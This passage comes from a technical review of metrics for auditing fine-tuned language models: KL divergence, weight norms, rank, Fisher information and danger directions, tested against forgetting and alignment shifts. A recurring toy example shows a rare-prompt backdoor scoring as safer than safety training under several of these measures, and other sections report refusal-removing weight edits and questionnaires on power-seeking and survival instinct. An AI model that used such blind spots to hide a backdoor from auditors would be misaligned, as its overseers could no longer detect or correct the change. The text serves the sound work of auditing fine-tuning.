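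To search for the cause, they needed a task on which they could run fine-tuning to the end many times, so they built ParityMNIST, which uses pictures of handwritten digits. The network answers with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are all correct for a picture of a 7. Like a request for an essay, the task has many equally good solutions. They trained a small three-layer network on 500 of these pictures and 500 pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. One SFT version taught the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another chose the label at random, between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. Each method produced about 500 results, counting checkpoints saved during training.

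When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digit task, the SFT and RL results fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71 in the language models. They attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, but a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting would also lower R².

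Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the idea by choosing the divergence themselves. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives 18% to each of the five even labels and 2% to each of the five odd ones. Deleting the odd labels and rescaling the rest gives 20% to each even label. This rescaled distribution is always correct and has a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 nats. Always answering 0 is just as accurate but has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.18) = 1.71 nats. When the researchers drew SFT labels from the rescaled distribution, which they call the oracle, the resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL itself. These tests are stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed what the model learned while keeping the algorithm fixed.

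RL tends to find low-divergence solutions because it trains on the model's own answers, which already have a reasonable probability. In a simplified setting, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. That minimum is −ln(starting success rate), so a model that is right one time in four must move at least ln 4 = 1.39 nats to be right every time. Even training with no side effects produces some divergence, so a high divergence on the new task may only mean that the model had a lot to learn.

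On the chemistry questions, they also separated the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of training against wrong answers. An algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from right and wrong answers written by other models behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore determined the divergence. Liu and colleagues, however, found that the concentration of the update in the weights depended on subtracting the group average and hardly at all on the source of the answers. The two measures seem to respond to different parts of the same algorithm.

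Shenfeld and colleagues compared forward KL with other possible predictors on ParityMNIST:

| Predictor | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted weight change | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
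| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in the weights, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights, and the spectral norm is the most that the matrix of changes can stretch any unit vector. The Fisher-weighted version counts a weight's change more heavily if the outputs are sensitive to that weight. Some networks showed no forgetting after large weight changes, while others showed a lot after small ones. The number of changed weights wasn't useful either, because low-precision arithmetic alone had made RL's updates look sparse.

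Forward KL performs only slightly better than reverse KL, but both perform far better than every measure of weights or activations. This ranking comes from one small image classifier, though, and the language-model experiments tested KL without a similar table comparing it with other measures.

More importantly for dispositions, these results concern lost capabilities. The clothing test and most of the language benchmarks measure whether the model can still do a task. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, comes close to testing values. A tuned model could keep all its benchmark scores and still flatter users more or seek more power. The R² of 0.96 between KL and forgetting on the clothing test is not evidence that KL would detect either change. Shenfeld and colleagues also offer no mechanism by which divergence on one task would damage another, so there is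 little basis for extending the result from abilities to values.

### Attempts to replicate the result

Later tests found weaker relationships. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the drop on non-target tasks, across all its models, methods and datasets, which, if linear, accounts for about 27% of the variation. A larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. Each KL estimate used only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the weakness.

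*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that more divergence means more forgetting. They added knowledge to models from either 5,000 invented news stories or 3,226 biomedical texts. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they compared per-token KL on the training documents with the loss of ability in instruction-following and mathematics. The four correlations for the news stories were all positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. For the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, down to −0.55, meaning that in those three cases runs with more divergence tended to lose less ability.

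Each of these correlations uses only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the eight does. Training on the biomedical texts also generally caused less forgetting, which left less variation to predict. The experiment therefore shows that someone comparing half a dozen realistic fine-tuning runs can't count on KL to rank them correctly, but it doesn't refute the KL result.

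Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning mostly damaged the abilities that had gained most when the developers turned the base model into an assistant. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. This fits the drift back toward the base model that Hunter and colleagues measured in personality traits. The earlier gain is a better guide to which abilities are at risk than KL, which gives only one number for the whole change.

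Davion and Rui provide a larger set of comparable runs. Across their 27 adapters, the rank correlation between KL and the change in accuracy on earlier benchmarks was −0.19 when KL was measured per token and −0.48 when it was measured per answer. As expected, more divergence went with lower accuracy, and the relationship was stronger for the per-answer measure. But average accuracy never changed by more than 3 points and each adapter had only one training seed, so chance could have greatly affected how the adapters ranked.

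Other work supports the relationship between KL and forgetting less than it may seem to. Khan and colleagues plot forgetting against KL from the starting model and describe a strong, steady rise. The methods form clusters, with SFT high on both measures and GRPO low on both. In their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SFT cut the score on a science benchmark from 66.9% to 42.3%, while GRPO left it at 66.7%. The plot separates SFT from GRPO, but it is weaker evidence that KL can rank runs of the same method. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, use KL as a stand-in for forgetting. They report KL curves for a Qwen model and benchmark losses for a Llama model, so they do not test whether one predicts the other. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relationship in a mathematical argument.

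KL on the new task can probably distinguish runs that forget a lot from runs that forget little, as in the usual comparison between SFT and RL. It ranks runs with similar amounts of forgetting much less reliably.

### Divergence and alignment

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, come closer to measuring dispositions. They fine-tuned four Qwen and Llama models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and on programming problems. Neither task was meant to change the models' values. They compared SFT, SFT with a KL penalty, and GRPO, and measured the effects on 15 dimensions of alignment in six groups:

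- **Safety:** refusal of harmful requests, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).
- **Factuality:** truthfulness and hallucination.
- **Stability of opinions:** consistency and sycophancy.
- **Social harm:** toxicity and bias.
- **Controllability:** acceptance of correction, self-awareness, power-seeking, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.
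- **Instruction-following:** obedience to explicit constraints on an answer.

Testing four models on 15 dimensions gives 60 comparisons with the starting models for each training method. The average absolute change in score was 4.96 percentage points under SFT and 1.53 under RL. Individual changes under SFT ranged from −26.0 to +18.4 points. Elcock and colleagues ran equivalence tests with a margin of 5 points. Under SFT, 32 of the 60 scores were equivalent to the starting model's, 18 had shifted and 10 were undecided. Under RL, 47 were equivalent, 3 had shifted and 10 were undecided. All three shifts under RL were in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more.

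The averages probably understate the shift. Each of the 60 scores combines the mathematics and programming runs, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. Some dimensions also combine several subtests. On the individual subtests, SFT shifted scores by an average of 8.76 points.

The SFT and RL runs also differed in more than the algorithm. The RL runs used a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005, and a lower learning rate. The penalty is unlikely to fully explain the low divergence under RL, since Shenfeld and colleagues found low divergence without one. Each combination of model, method and task had only one seed. Most of the controllability tests are multiple-choice questions, which Elcock and colleagues scored from the probabilities of the two options. These tests measure what a model endorses on a questionnaire, and it could behave differently with real access to money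 or computers.

Dispositions changed at different speeds during training. During SFT on mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B lost 7.4 points in instruction-following by the first checkpoint and a total of 11.8 by the end. In some runs, sycophancy got worse early and later partly recovered while the model's activations kept moving away from where they started, so distance from the starting model does not always track a particular behavior. Stopping early would not necessarily help, because much of the damage was done by the time the models had learned the task.

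Elcock and colleagues also looked for the changes inside the models. For seven of the dimensions they found a trait direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on text that shows a trait and on text that shows its opposite. They then measured how far apart the two averages were after fine-tuning, relative to the distance before. SFT often brought them closer together, while RL mostly left them alone. Across checkpoints, this ratio correlated with the measured change in behavior for every trait:

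| Trait | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotyping | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Acceptance of correction | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |

These correlations are stronger than most of those between KL and forgetting, and they concern the dispositions themselves. But researchers must first name each trait and find its direction. The sign also varies, so they can't tell from the ratio whether a trait has increased until they have compared the ratio with behavior. If several checkpoints come from the same run, they are not independent, and the true uncertainty would be wider than the intervals.

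The most direct evidence about divergence comes from the KL penalty, which changes what SFT minimizes:

training loss = SFT loss + β × KL(tuned model‖starting model)

At β = 0 this is ordinary SFT, and a larger β holds the model's outputs closer to the starting model's. Elcock and colleagues tried three strengths on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B and compared 112 detailed scores with those of the starting models:

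| β | Average shift (points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the average shift. The researchers set the penalty themselves, so this result supports a causal link between divergence and changes in alignment more strongly than a correlation would, at least for SFT on these two tasks. It doesn't establish how well a measured KL would predict the change in any one disposition, because they did not compare each run's KL with its shifts.

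Weaker penalties may achieve little. At β = 0.1 the average shift was still 3.8 points, and Padmanabhan and colleagues had mixed results with forgetting at the same strength. When they trained on the news stories, the penalty recovered most of the instruction-following that Qwen-2.5-3B lost under ordinary fine-tuning. It made the loss worse in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 85.3% before training, 68.1% after training without the penalty, and 64.9% after training with it.

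A KL penalty also limits good changes. SFT improved about as many of the 60 alignment scores as it worsened, and Elcock and colleagues found that a stronger penalty shrank the improvements along with the damage. In the two-weight example, the reverse KL they penalize is 0.0067 nats for update B, the safety training, and 0.0049 for update A, the backdoor, so the safety training would incur the larger penalty.

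## Distance between the weights, plain and weighted by Fisher information

Comparing outputs misses update A unless the reference set includes rare prompts, but comparing weights requires no prompts. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones reveals every stored change, however rarely it affects an answer. It is hard, though, to reduce billions of differences to a number that tracks behavior.

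### The common distances

For a single weight matrix, let W₀ be the original and ΔW the tuned matrix minus W₀. Four measures of size are common:

| Measure | Calculation | Value if ΔW has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Add up the absolute values of the entries | 7 |
| Frobenius norm | Square the entries, add them up, take the square root | 5 |
| Spectral norm | Find the most that ΔW can stretch a vector of length 1 | 4 |
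| Relative change | Divide the Frobenius norm of ΔW by that of W₀ | 0.1, if W₀ has norm 50 |

The Frobenius norm of the difference between the weight matrices before and after fine-tuning is their L2, or Euclidean, distance. Researchers often calculate relative change layer by layer, because layers differ in scale.

Whether one update is larger than another can depend on the norm. Changing a million entries by 0.001 each gives an L1 norm of 1,000 and a Frobenius norm of 1, while changing one entry by 1 gives 1 on both. The spectral norm has the clearest link to what a layer computes. For an input h, the update changes the layer's output by ΔW·h, and the length of that change is at most the spectral norm of ΔW times the length of h. This bound is a worst case, and real inputs may never point in the direction that ΔW stretches most.

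In the two-weight example, updates A and B each change one weight by 10, so both have an L1 norm and a Euclidean length of 10. We can't use these distances to distinguish a backdoor from safety training. Relative change is undefined here because the starting weights are 0.

### Why a distance has no fixed meaning

Very different weights can produce the same function. For example, suppose a network has two layers of one weight each, and its output is w₂ × w₁ × x. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. If both weights start at 1, this moves them to (10, 0.1), a distance of √(9² + 0.9²) = 9.0. Changing only w₂, from 1 to −1, moves the weights a distance of just 2 but reverses the sign of every output.

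The weights of a transformer language model can also change without affecting its output. An attention layer multiplies its inputs by a value matrix, takes weighted averages, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor leaves the layer's output unchanged. The factors B and A of a LoRA adapter can be rescaled in the same way, so any measurement of an adapter's size should use the product B·A.

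Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a given set of weights and takes small steps, so it is unlikely to produce a pure rescaling. Distances between runs from the same starting model therefore have some meaning, but the effect of a weight change of a given size depends on its direction.

### Weight distance compared with measured behavior

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) tested whether relative weight change predicts forgetting in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Xia fine-tuned CLIP on four image datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA at several learning rates, and measured how much of its original accuracy it kept on a separate set of everyday images. The rank correlation between weight change and the share of accuracy retained was −0.84 over 48 runs on two of the datasets and −0.88 over 48 runs on the other two.

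Despite those correlations, weight change can be a poor guide for a developer, who usually has to choose between runs that learned the new task about equally well. Among the runs on a dataset of textures that came within two points of the best accuracy, choosing by weight change would have meant taking one that kept 23.0% of the original ability when another kept 86.2%. Much of the overall correlation probably comes from the learning rate, since higher rates both moved the weights further and generally caused more forgetting. The location of the change also matters. Training only the last block of the network at a high learning rate moved the weights more than training the whole network at a lower rate, but it preserved 83.8% of the original ability, compared with 22.3%.

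A behavior can also come back while the weights that removed it stay almost exactly as they were. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, first edited five language models to stop them refusing harmful requests. They found a trait direction d for refusal, a vector of length 1, and removed it from what each matrix W adds to the activations:

W_edited = W − d dᵀ W

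For three of the models they removed the direction completely, and for the other two they reduced it by an amount chosen for each layer. On average, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the edited models on a general instruction dataset where only about 0.1% of answers were refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 61%. One model's rate went from 60% to 4% and then to 62%. The same fine-tuning changed the refusal rate of unedited models very little, so the training data did not simply push every model toward refusing.

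To see whether training had undone the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how much of each matrix's component along d had returned:

recovery = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A value of 0 means the edit is intact and 1 means the component has regained its original strength. Recovery averaged 1.0% in the SFT runs where refusals returned. Across all 20 runs, which included RL and a second edit that made answers shorter, it averaged 0.4% and never exceeded 2%. The correlation between the component's recovery and the recovery of behavior was 0.23, which is not significant with 20 runs.

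Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions, but these changes were nearly at right angles to the pattern that the edit had deleted, so the models must have recovered the behavior by some other route, which Glass and colleagues did not trace. Finding a safety edit still present in the weights is therefore poor evidence that the edit still works.

### The rank of an update

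One can also measure how many independent directions the update uses. The singular values of a matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4 has singular values 4 and 3, so its rank is 2.

Rank in this strict sense is rarely informative for full fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every algorithm they tried. Researchers therefore use less strict measures. One is the number of singular values above 1% of the largest. Another is the stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁², which is 25/16 = 1.56 for the same matrix and falls toward 1 as a single direction comes to dominate.

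These versions can give opposite impressions of the same update. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on several kinds of data and compared the updates with random noise. The table gives each measure as a percentage of the highest possible rank. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to prefer one of two answers.

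| Matrix | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions (SFT) | 97.3% | 9.7% |
| Update from Wikipedia articles | 97.2% | 9.3% |
| Update from Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% |
| Update from DPO | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Update from DPO, half the preferences reversed | 96.7% | 5.5% |
| Update from Wikipedia with its words shuffled | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% |
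| Starting weights | 97.6% | 17.8% |

The instruction update looks almost like noise on the simple count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

Neither measure identifies what the model learned. Training on instructions, encyclopedia articles and code gave nearly the same values. Training on real preferences and on half-reversed ones also gave nearly the same values, even though the half-reversed ones taught the model nothing. The shuffled text produced the most concentrated update. Liu and colleagues' finding that RL concentrates an update in a few directions is therefore about the algorithm, and doesn't show that RL changes fewer behaviors.

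Altaf also found that the difference between two unrelated checkpoints can look like a fine-tuning update. The published SFT version of OLMo 2 1B was not fine-tuned from the main published version of its base model, but the difference between the two had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% of the real SFT update. The mismatch was clear from the cosine similarity between the weights themselves, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.00 for the wrong base model and 0.995 for the right one.

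Some studies instead compare the rank of the whole weight matrix before and after training, and treat an unchanged rank as a sign that training was superficial. Altaf tested this by adding random noise to the weights, of the same size as a real update. The rank hardly changed, but the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60% to 5%.

### Sparsity and rounding

Sparsity is the share of weights that an update leaves unchanged. Much of the sparsity reported for RL updates comes from rounding, so earlier reports that RL changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights are weaker evidence of a small, targeted edit than they seem.

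Most language models use bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits. The gaps between the numbers it can represent grow with the size of the number. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008. RL typically changes a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the stored number changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

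If training also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, the small changes add up there and eventually show in the bfloat16 version. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although about 99% of the gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight, were not zero. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes 32-bit updates that change nearly every weight but leave about 99% of the bfloat16 weights unchanged.

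If training stores the weights only in bfloat16, small changes to them are permanently lost. Altaf's first runs stored them this way, and 77–98% of the weights never changed. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL training in 32-bit precision, the weight changes were no longer sparse, and the models performed identically.

The number of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the test used. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) warns against treating two weights as equal whenever they differ by less than a fixed amount. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a weight that went from 0.0001 to 0.000105 would count as unchanged, although it moved by 5% and bfloat16 can store the difference. A test that accounts for bfloat16's precision still finds that RL leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does. This is expected from RL's lower learning rates and is not evidence that RL changed fewer dispositions.

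### Fisher information

Fisher information makes it possible to weight each change by its effect on the outputs. Let θ be the list of all the starting model's weights, and let g(y) be the gradient of ln p(y), which lists how fast the log-probability of answer y changes as each weight changes. The Fisher information matrix is

F = the average of g(y) g(y)ᵀ over the reference prompts and over answers drawn from the starting model

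F has one row and one column for each weight. A diagonal entry is the average squared slope for one weight. An off-diagonal entry shows whether two weights tend to change the log-probabilities in the same direction.

F is useful because it approximates the KL divergence that a small update Δ causes. To derive this, start from the definition of forward KL on one prompt:

KL = average over y of [ln p_θ(y) − ln p_θ₊Δ(y)]

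For a small Δ, a Taylor expansion gives

ln p_θ₊Δ(y) ≈ ln p_θ(y) + Δᵀg(y) + ½ ΔᵀH(y)Δ

where H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of ln p(y). Substituting this into the definition cancels ln p_θ(y) and leaves

KL ≈ −Δᵀ × (average of g) − ½ Δᵀ × (average of H) × Δ

The average of g is zero. By the chain rule, g(y) = ∇p(y)/p(y). Averaging weights each g(y) by p(y), which cancels the denominator, so the average is Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y). The probabilities always add up to 1, so this gradient is zero.

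The second derivative works in a similar way. Differentiating g again gives H(y) = ∇²p(y)/p(y) − g(y)g(y)ᵀ. The average of the first part is ∇² Σ p(y), which is zero for the same reason, and the average of the second part is −F. Therefore

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Averaging both sides over the reference prompts gives the result for the whole set. The same approximation holds for reverse KL, because the two directions differ only in higher-order terms. Since the formula is quadratic, halving a small update cuts the KL to a quarter.

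*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives an example of what the weighting does. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" 50% each after "She poured the milk into the". Raising the logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) of "cup" by 0.1 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.1 changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats. Making the same changes to the logits of two words that almost never follow gives a KL of nearly zero. Xu also altered the final activations of ten language models in the directions that the output layer amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the predictions several times as much.

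### The diagonal approximation, the prompts and the cost

Nobody can store the full matrix for a large model. With 8 billion weights it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Most studies therefore keep only the 8 billion diagonal entries, as Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, do:

F_jj ≈ the average over examples of (slope of ln p(y) for weight j)²

The diagonal version ignores how weights interact. Suppose a network's output, w₂ × w₁ × x, is the log-odds of an answer, with x = 1 and both weights at 1. The log-odds react equally to both weights, so all four entries of F are 0.197. For the move (+0.1, −0.1), the full formula correctly gives almost no change, since 1.1 × 0.9 is nearly 1. For (+0.1, +0.1), it gives 0.0039 nats. The diagonal version gives 0.0020 nats for both, as it would for any move of the same length, even though the first is a small rescaling that barely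 affects the output.

Many studies also use the answers in a dataset instead of answers drawn from the model, and the result is called the empirical Fisher. In the two-weight example, the correct sensitivity on one prompt is p(1 − p) = 0.0066, where p is the starting model's 0.67% chance of a harmful answer. The empirical Fisher is p² = 0.000045, about 150 times too small, if every answer in the dataset is harmless, and (1 − p)² = 0.99, about 150 times too large, if every answer is harmful. So an empirical Fisher calculated on answers that the starting model would rarely give doesn't approximate KL.

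The choice of reference prompts changes what F measures. A high entry marks a weight that training should probably leave unchanged if the prompts test old abilities, but it can mark a weight worth training if they come from the new task. Pang and colleagues placed LoRA adapters only in layers that they expected to be sensitive on the new task. In Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary LoRA training on mathematics raised the average mathematics score from 55.0 to 65.8 but cut the common-sense score from 59.1 to 43.8. The selective version raised the mathematics score to 66.9 and cut the common-sense score only to 58.1.

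Even the diagonal requires a backward pass, the compute-heavy step that calculates the slopes, and each example's slopes have to be squared before averaging. Pang and colleagues avoided this computation by comparing each layer's input with its output. Layers whose input and output were more similar tended to have lower empirical Fisher scores, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. This comparison is good enough for choosing layers, but it doesn't provide the Fisher entries needed to estimate a KL.

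### How far the approximation reaches

In the two-weight example, each prompt depends on only one weight, so the off-diagonal entries of F are zero and the diagonal version is exact. The entry for w₁ is 0.999 × p(1 − p) = 0.0066, and the entry for w₂ is 0.001 × p(1 − p) = 0.0000066. Since each update changes one weight by 10, the formula multiplies its entry by ½ × 10² = 50:

| Measure | Update A | Update B |
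|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 10 | 10 |
| ½ ΔᵀFΔ (nats) | 0.00033 | 0.33 |
| True forward KL (nats) | 0.0049 | 0.060 |

The estimate is about 15 times too low for A and 5.5 times too high for B because F describes how sensitive the outputs are at the starting weights, and that sensitivity changes as the weights change. As update A raises the log-odds on rare prompts from −5 to 5, the sensitivity on those prompts increases from 0.0066 to 0.25 at the halfway point. As update B lowers the log-odds on common prompts from −5 to −15, the sensitivity drops almost to zero. For a change of 0.1 to either weight, the formula would be within about 3% of the true KL.

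A better approximation would still not reveal the backdoor. F is 999 times as large for w₁ as for w₂ only because common prompts are 999 times as frequent as rare ones. If half the reference prompts were rare, A and B would both get 0.17.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested how far the quadratic relationship extends in real models. The study made 802 altered copies of 19 language models by rounding weights, deleting weights or layers, and adding noise, among other methods, and counted how often the most probable next token changed. For small alterations, this count should grow in proportion to the size of the alteration, while KL should grow with the square of that size, so the ratio of the count to √KL should be constant. The ratio was constant up to a KL of about 0.25 nats per token and rose at higher KL.

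Felicio didn't test fine-tuning, and the 0.25 figure may not apply to it, because compression disturbs a model's choices much as random noise does, whereas training strongly shifts the probabilities of certain answers. The formula fails for update B even though B's true KL is only 0.060 nats, well inside Felicio's range, because B shifts the log-odds by 10. Some real runs, such as Davion and Rui's logic-puzzle adapter, are also far outside that range.

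### Fisher-weighted distance and forgetting

Fisher information might still help to rank runs even where the formula gives the wrong KL. *Elastic weight consolidation*, a training method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalizes changes to weights that have high Fisher information on earlier tasks.

*MIXSD* (2026) tests the ranking across several training methods. The experiments taught three Qwen3 models new information, such as invented facts. SFT used fixed answers, while the alternatives used answers that the model had partly generated itself and to which it assigned higher probability. Some SFT and MIXSD runs moved the weights a similar distance but damaged the models by very different amounts. On one set of facts, SFT cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five general benchmarks from 82.6% to 43.2%, while one version of MIXSD left it at 77.5%.

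To separate direction from distance, *MIXSD* defines an alignment ratio:

R = (ΔᵀFΔ / ‖Δ‖²) / (average diagonal entry of F)

R is above 1 if the update lies mainly in sensitive directions and below 1 if it mostly avoids them. The estimate of F used the diagonal approximation and 979 examples from the five general benchmarks. With about 40 checkpoints for each model, the correlations with forgetting were:

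| Model | Squared distance | Alignment ratio R |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.57 |

R was the better predictor in all three models. But the test favored R, because the examples used to estimate F came from the same benchmarks that measured the forgetting. An auditor who doesn't know which abilities or dispositions are at risk can't choose examples that match the damage.

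Shenfeld and colleagues had a similar advantage because they calculated F on inputs from the old task, but their Fisher-weighted distance still did much worse than forward KL. This may be because their updates were too large for a local approximation to be accurate.

For the two-weight example, R is 2.0 for update B and 0.002 for update A. On this scale the backdoor looks extremely safe.

### Direction under a fixed budget

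If an update has to stay within a given KL, the remaining choice is its direction. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, build their account of fine-tuning on this idea. For a small update, the loss on the new task changes by about gᵀΔ, where g is now the gradient of that loss. The problem is then to make gᵀΔ as negative as possible while keeping ½ΔᵀFΔ within the budget. The best direction is

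Δ ∝ −F⁻¹g

When F is diagonal, this divides each weight's gradient by its Fisher entry, so the weights that matter least on the reference prompts move furthest for a given gradient. In the two-weight example, the same gradient would move w₂ 999 times as far as w₁. Changes like update A would therefore use the least of a KL budget measured mostly on common prompts.

Yuan and colleagues varied which layers they trained and compared the results, but they didn't calculate this direction for real models. They trained Qwen3-8B on translations in more than 100 languages and measured general ability with tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. The translation scores below are for translating from four chosen languages into the others.

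| What they trained | KL | Change in translation | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.32 | −5.0 | −37.8 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.11 | −6.3 | −7.7 |
| Bottom 16 layers | 0.10 | −10.0 | −3.1 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 8 | 0.12 | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| With a weak KL penalty | 0.23 | −0.3 | −23.6 |
| With a strong KL penalty | 0.05 | −1.1 | −3.4 |

Runs with similar KL can have very different results. Three of these runs had a KL between 0.10 and 0.12. One improved translation without changing general ability, while the other two made both worse.

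The paper's subtitle claims that "only direction matters" in fine-tuning, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The theory holds distance fixed and varies only direction, so it can't show that distance is unimportant. The table suggests that distance does matter, because the loss of general ability shrank from 23.6 points to 3.4 as the KL penalty got stronger and the divergence fell from 0.23 to 0.05. Yuan and colleagues also measured only abilities, so their results don't show which directions in weight space preserve a model's honesty or its refusal of harmful requests.

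### Danger directions in weight space

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked for directions in weight space connected with safety. They fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and subtracted the starting weights from the result to get a "danger direction". They got a "safety direction" in the same way, by training the model with DPO on safety preferences. To check these directions, they moved the starting weights along each one by different amounts. The model became less safe the further they moved along the danger direction, and safer as they moved along the safety direction.

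They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, and tracked the total update at each step. Its projection onto a direction V is

projection = Δᵀ V / ‖V‖

The projection onto V measures how far the weights have moved along V, and is positive for movement toward V and negative for movement away. The projections onto two danger directions, derived from different sets of harmful data, rose steadily through training, while the projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero. Although the training data was harmless, the safety score given by a separate grading model fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0.

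Most of the loss of safety came after the drift had slowed. While the projection rose from 0 to 6.0, the score dropped only from 5.0 to 4.0, so a developer who extrapolated from this early part of the run would have badly underestimated the damage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model lies in a safe region of weight space that tolerates moderate changes, and that safety collapses once training leaves it.

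The steering check shows that moving along a danger direction can make a model less safe, but the fine-tuning run shows only that drift and loss of safety occurred together. Both danger directions came from SFT, and the run on Dolly also used SFT, while the safety direction came from DPO. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect what SFT does to any model. A stronger test would be to subtract the danger component from the tuned model and check whether it becomes safe again.

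Comparing an update with updates from both harmful and harmless training would help separate these explanations. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) proposes a score that does this, called TRACE. It rates an unknown update by whether it is closer to updates from training a model to comply with harmful requests or to updates from non-harmful training. The full reference set has 16 runs for each training objective. The method needs no prompts but does need a trusted copy of the starting model.

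Projection is the only distance in this section with a sign, so it can distinguish update B from its opposite. Suppose an investigator trains the two-weight model to give harmful answers to common prompts. The danger direction is then an increase in w₁. Update B has a projection of −10 onto this direction, which correctly marks it as a move away from harm. Update A has a projection of 0 because it does not change w₁. To detect update A, the investigator would have to include the rare prompts in the harmful training data.

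## Description length: how many bits the update needs

Updates A and B are equally long as vectors, but updates can also be compared by description length. This is the number of bits in the shortest message that would let someone who already has the starting model reproduce the update's effect well enough. A rescaling that leaves every output the same needs no bits, however far it moves the weights.

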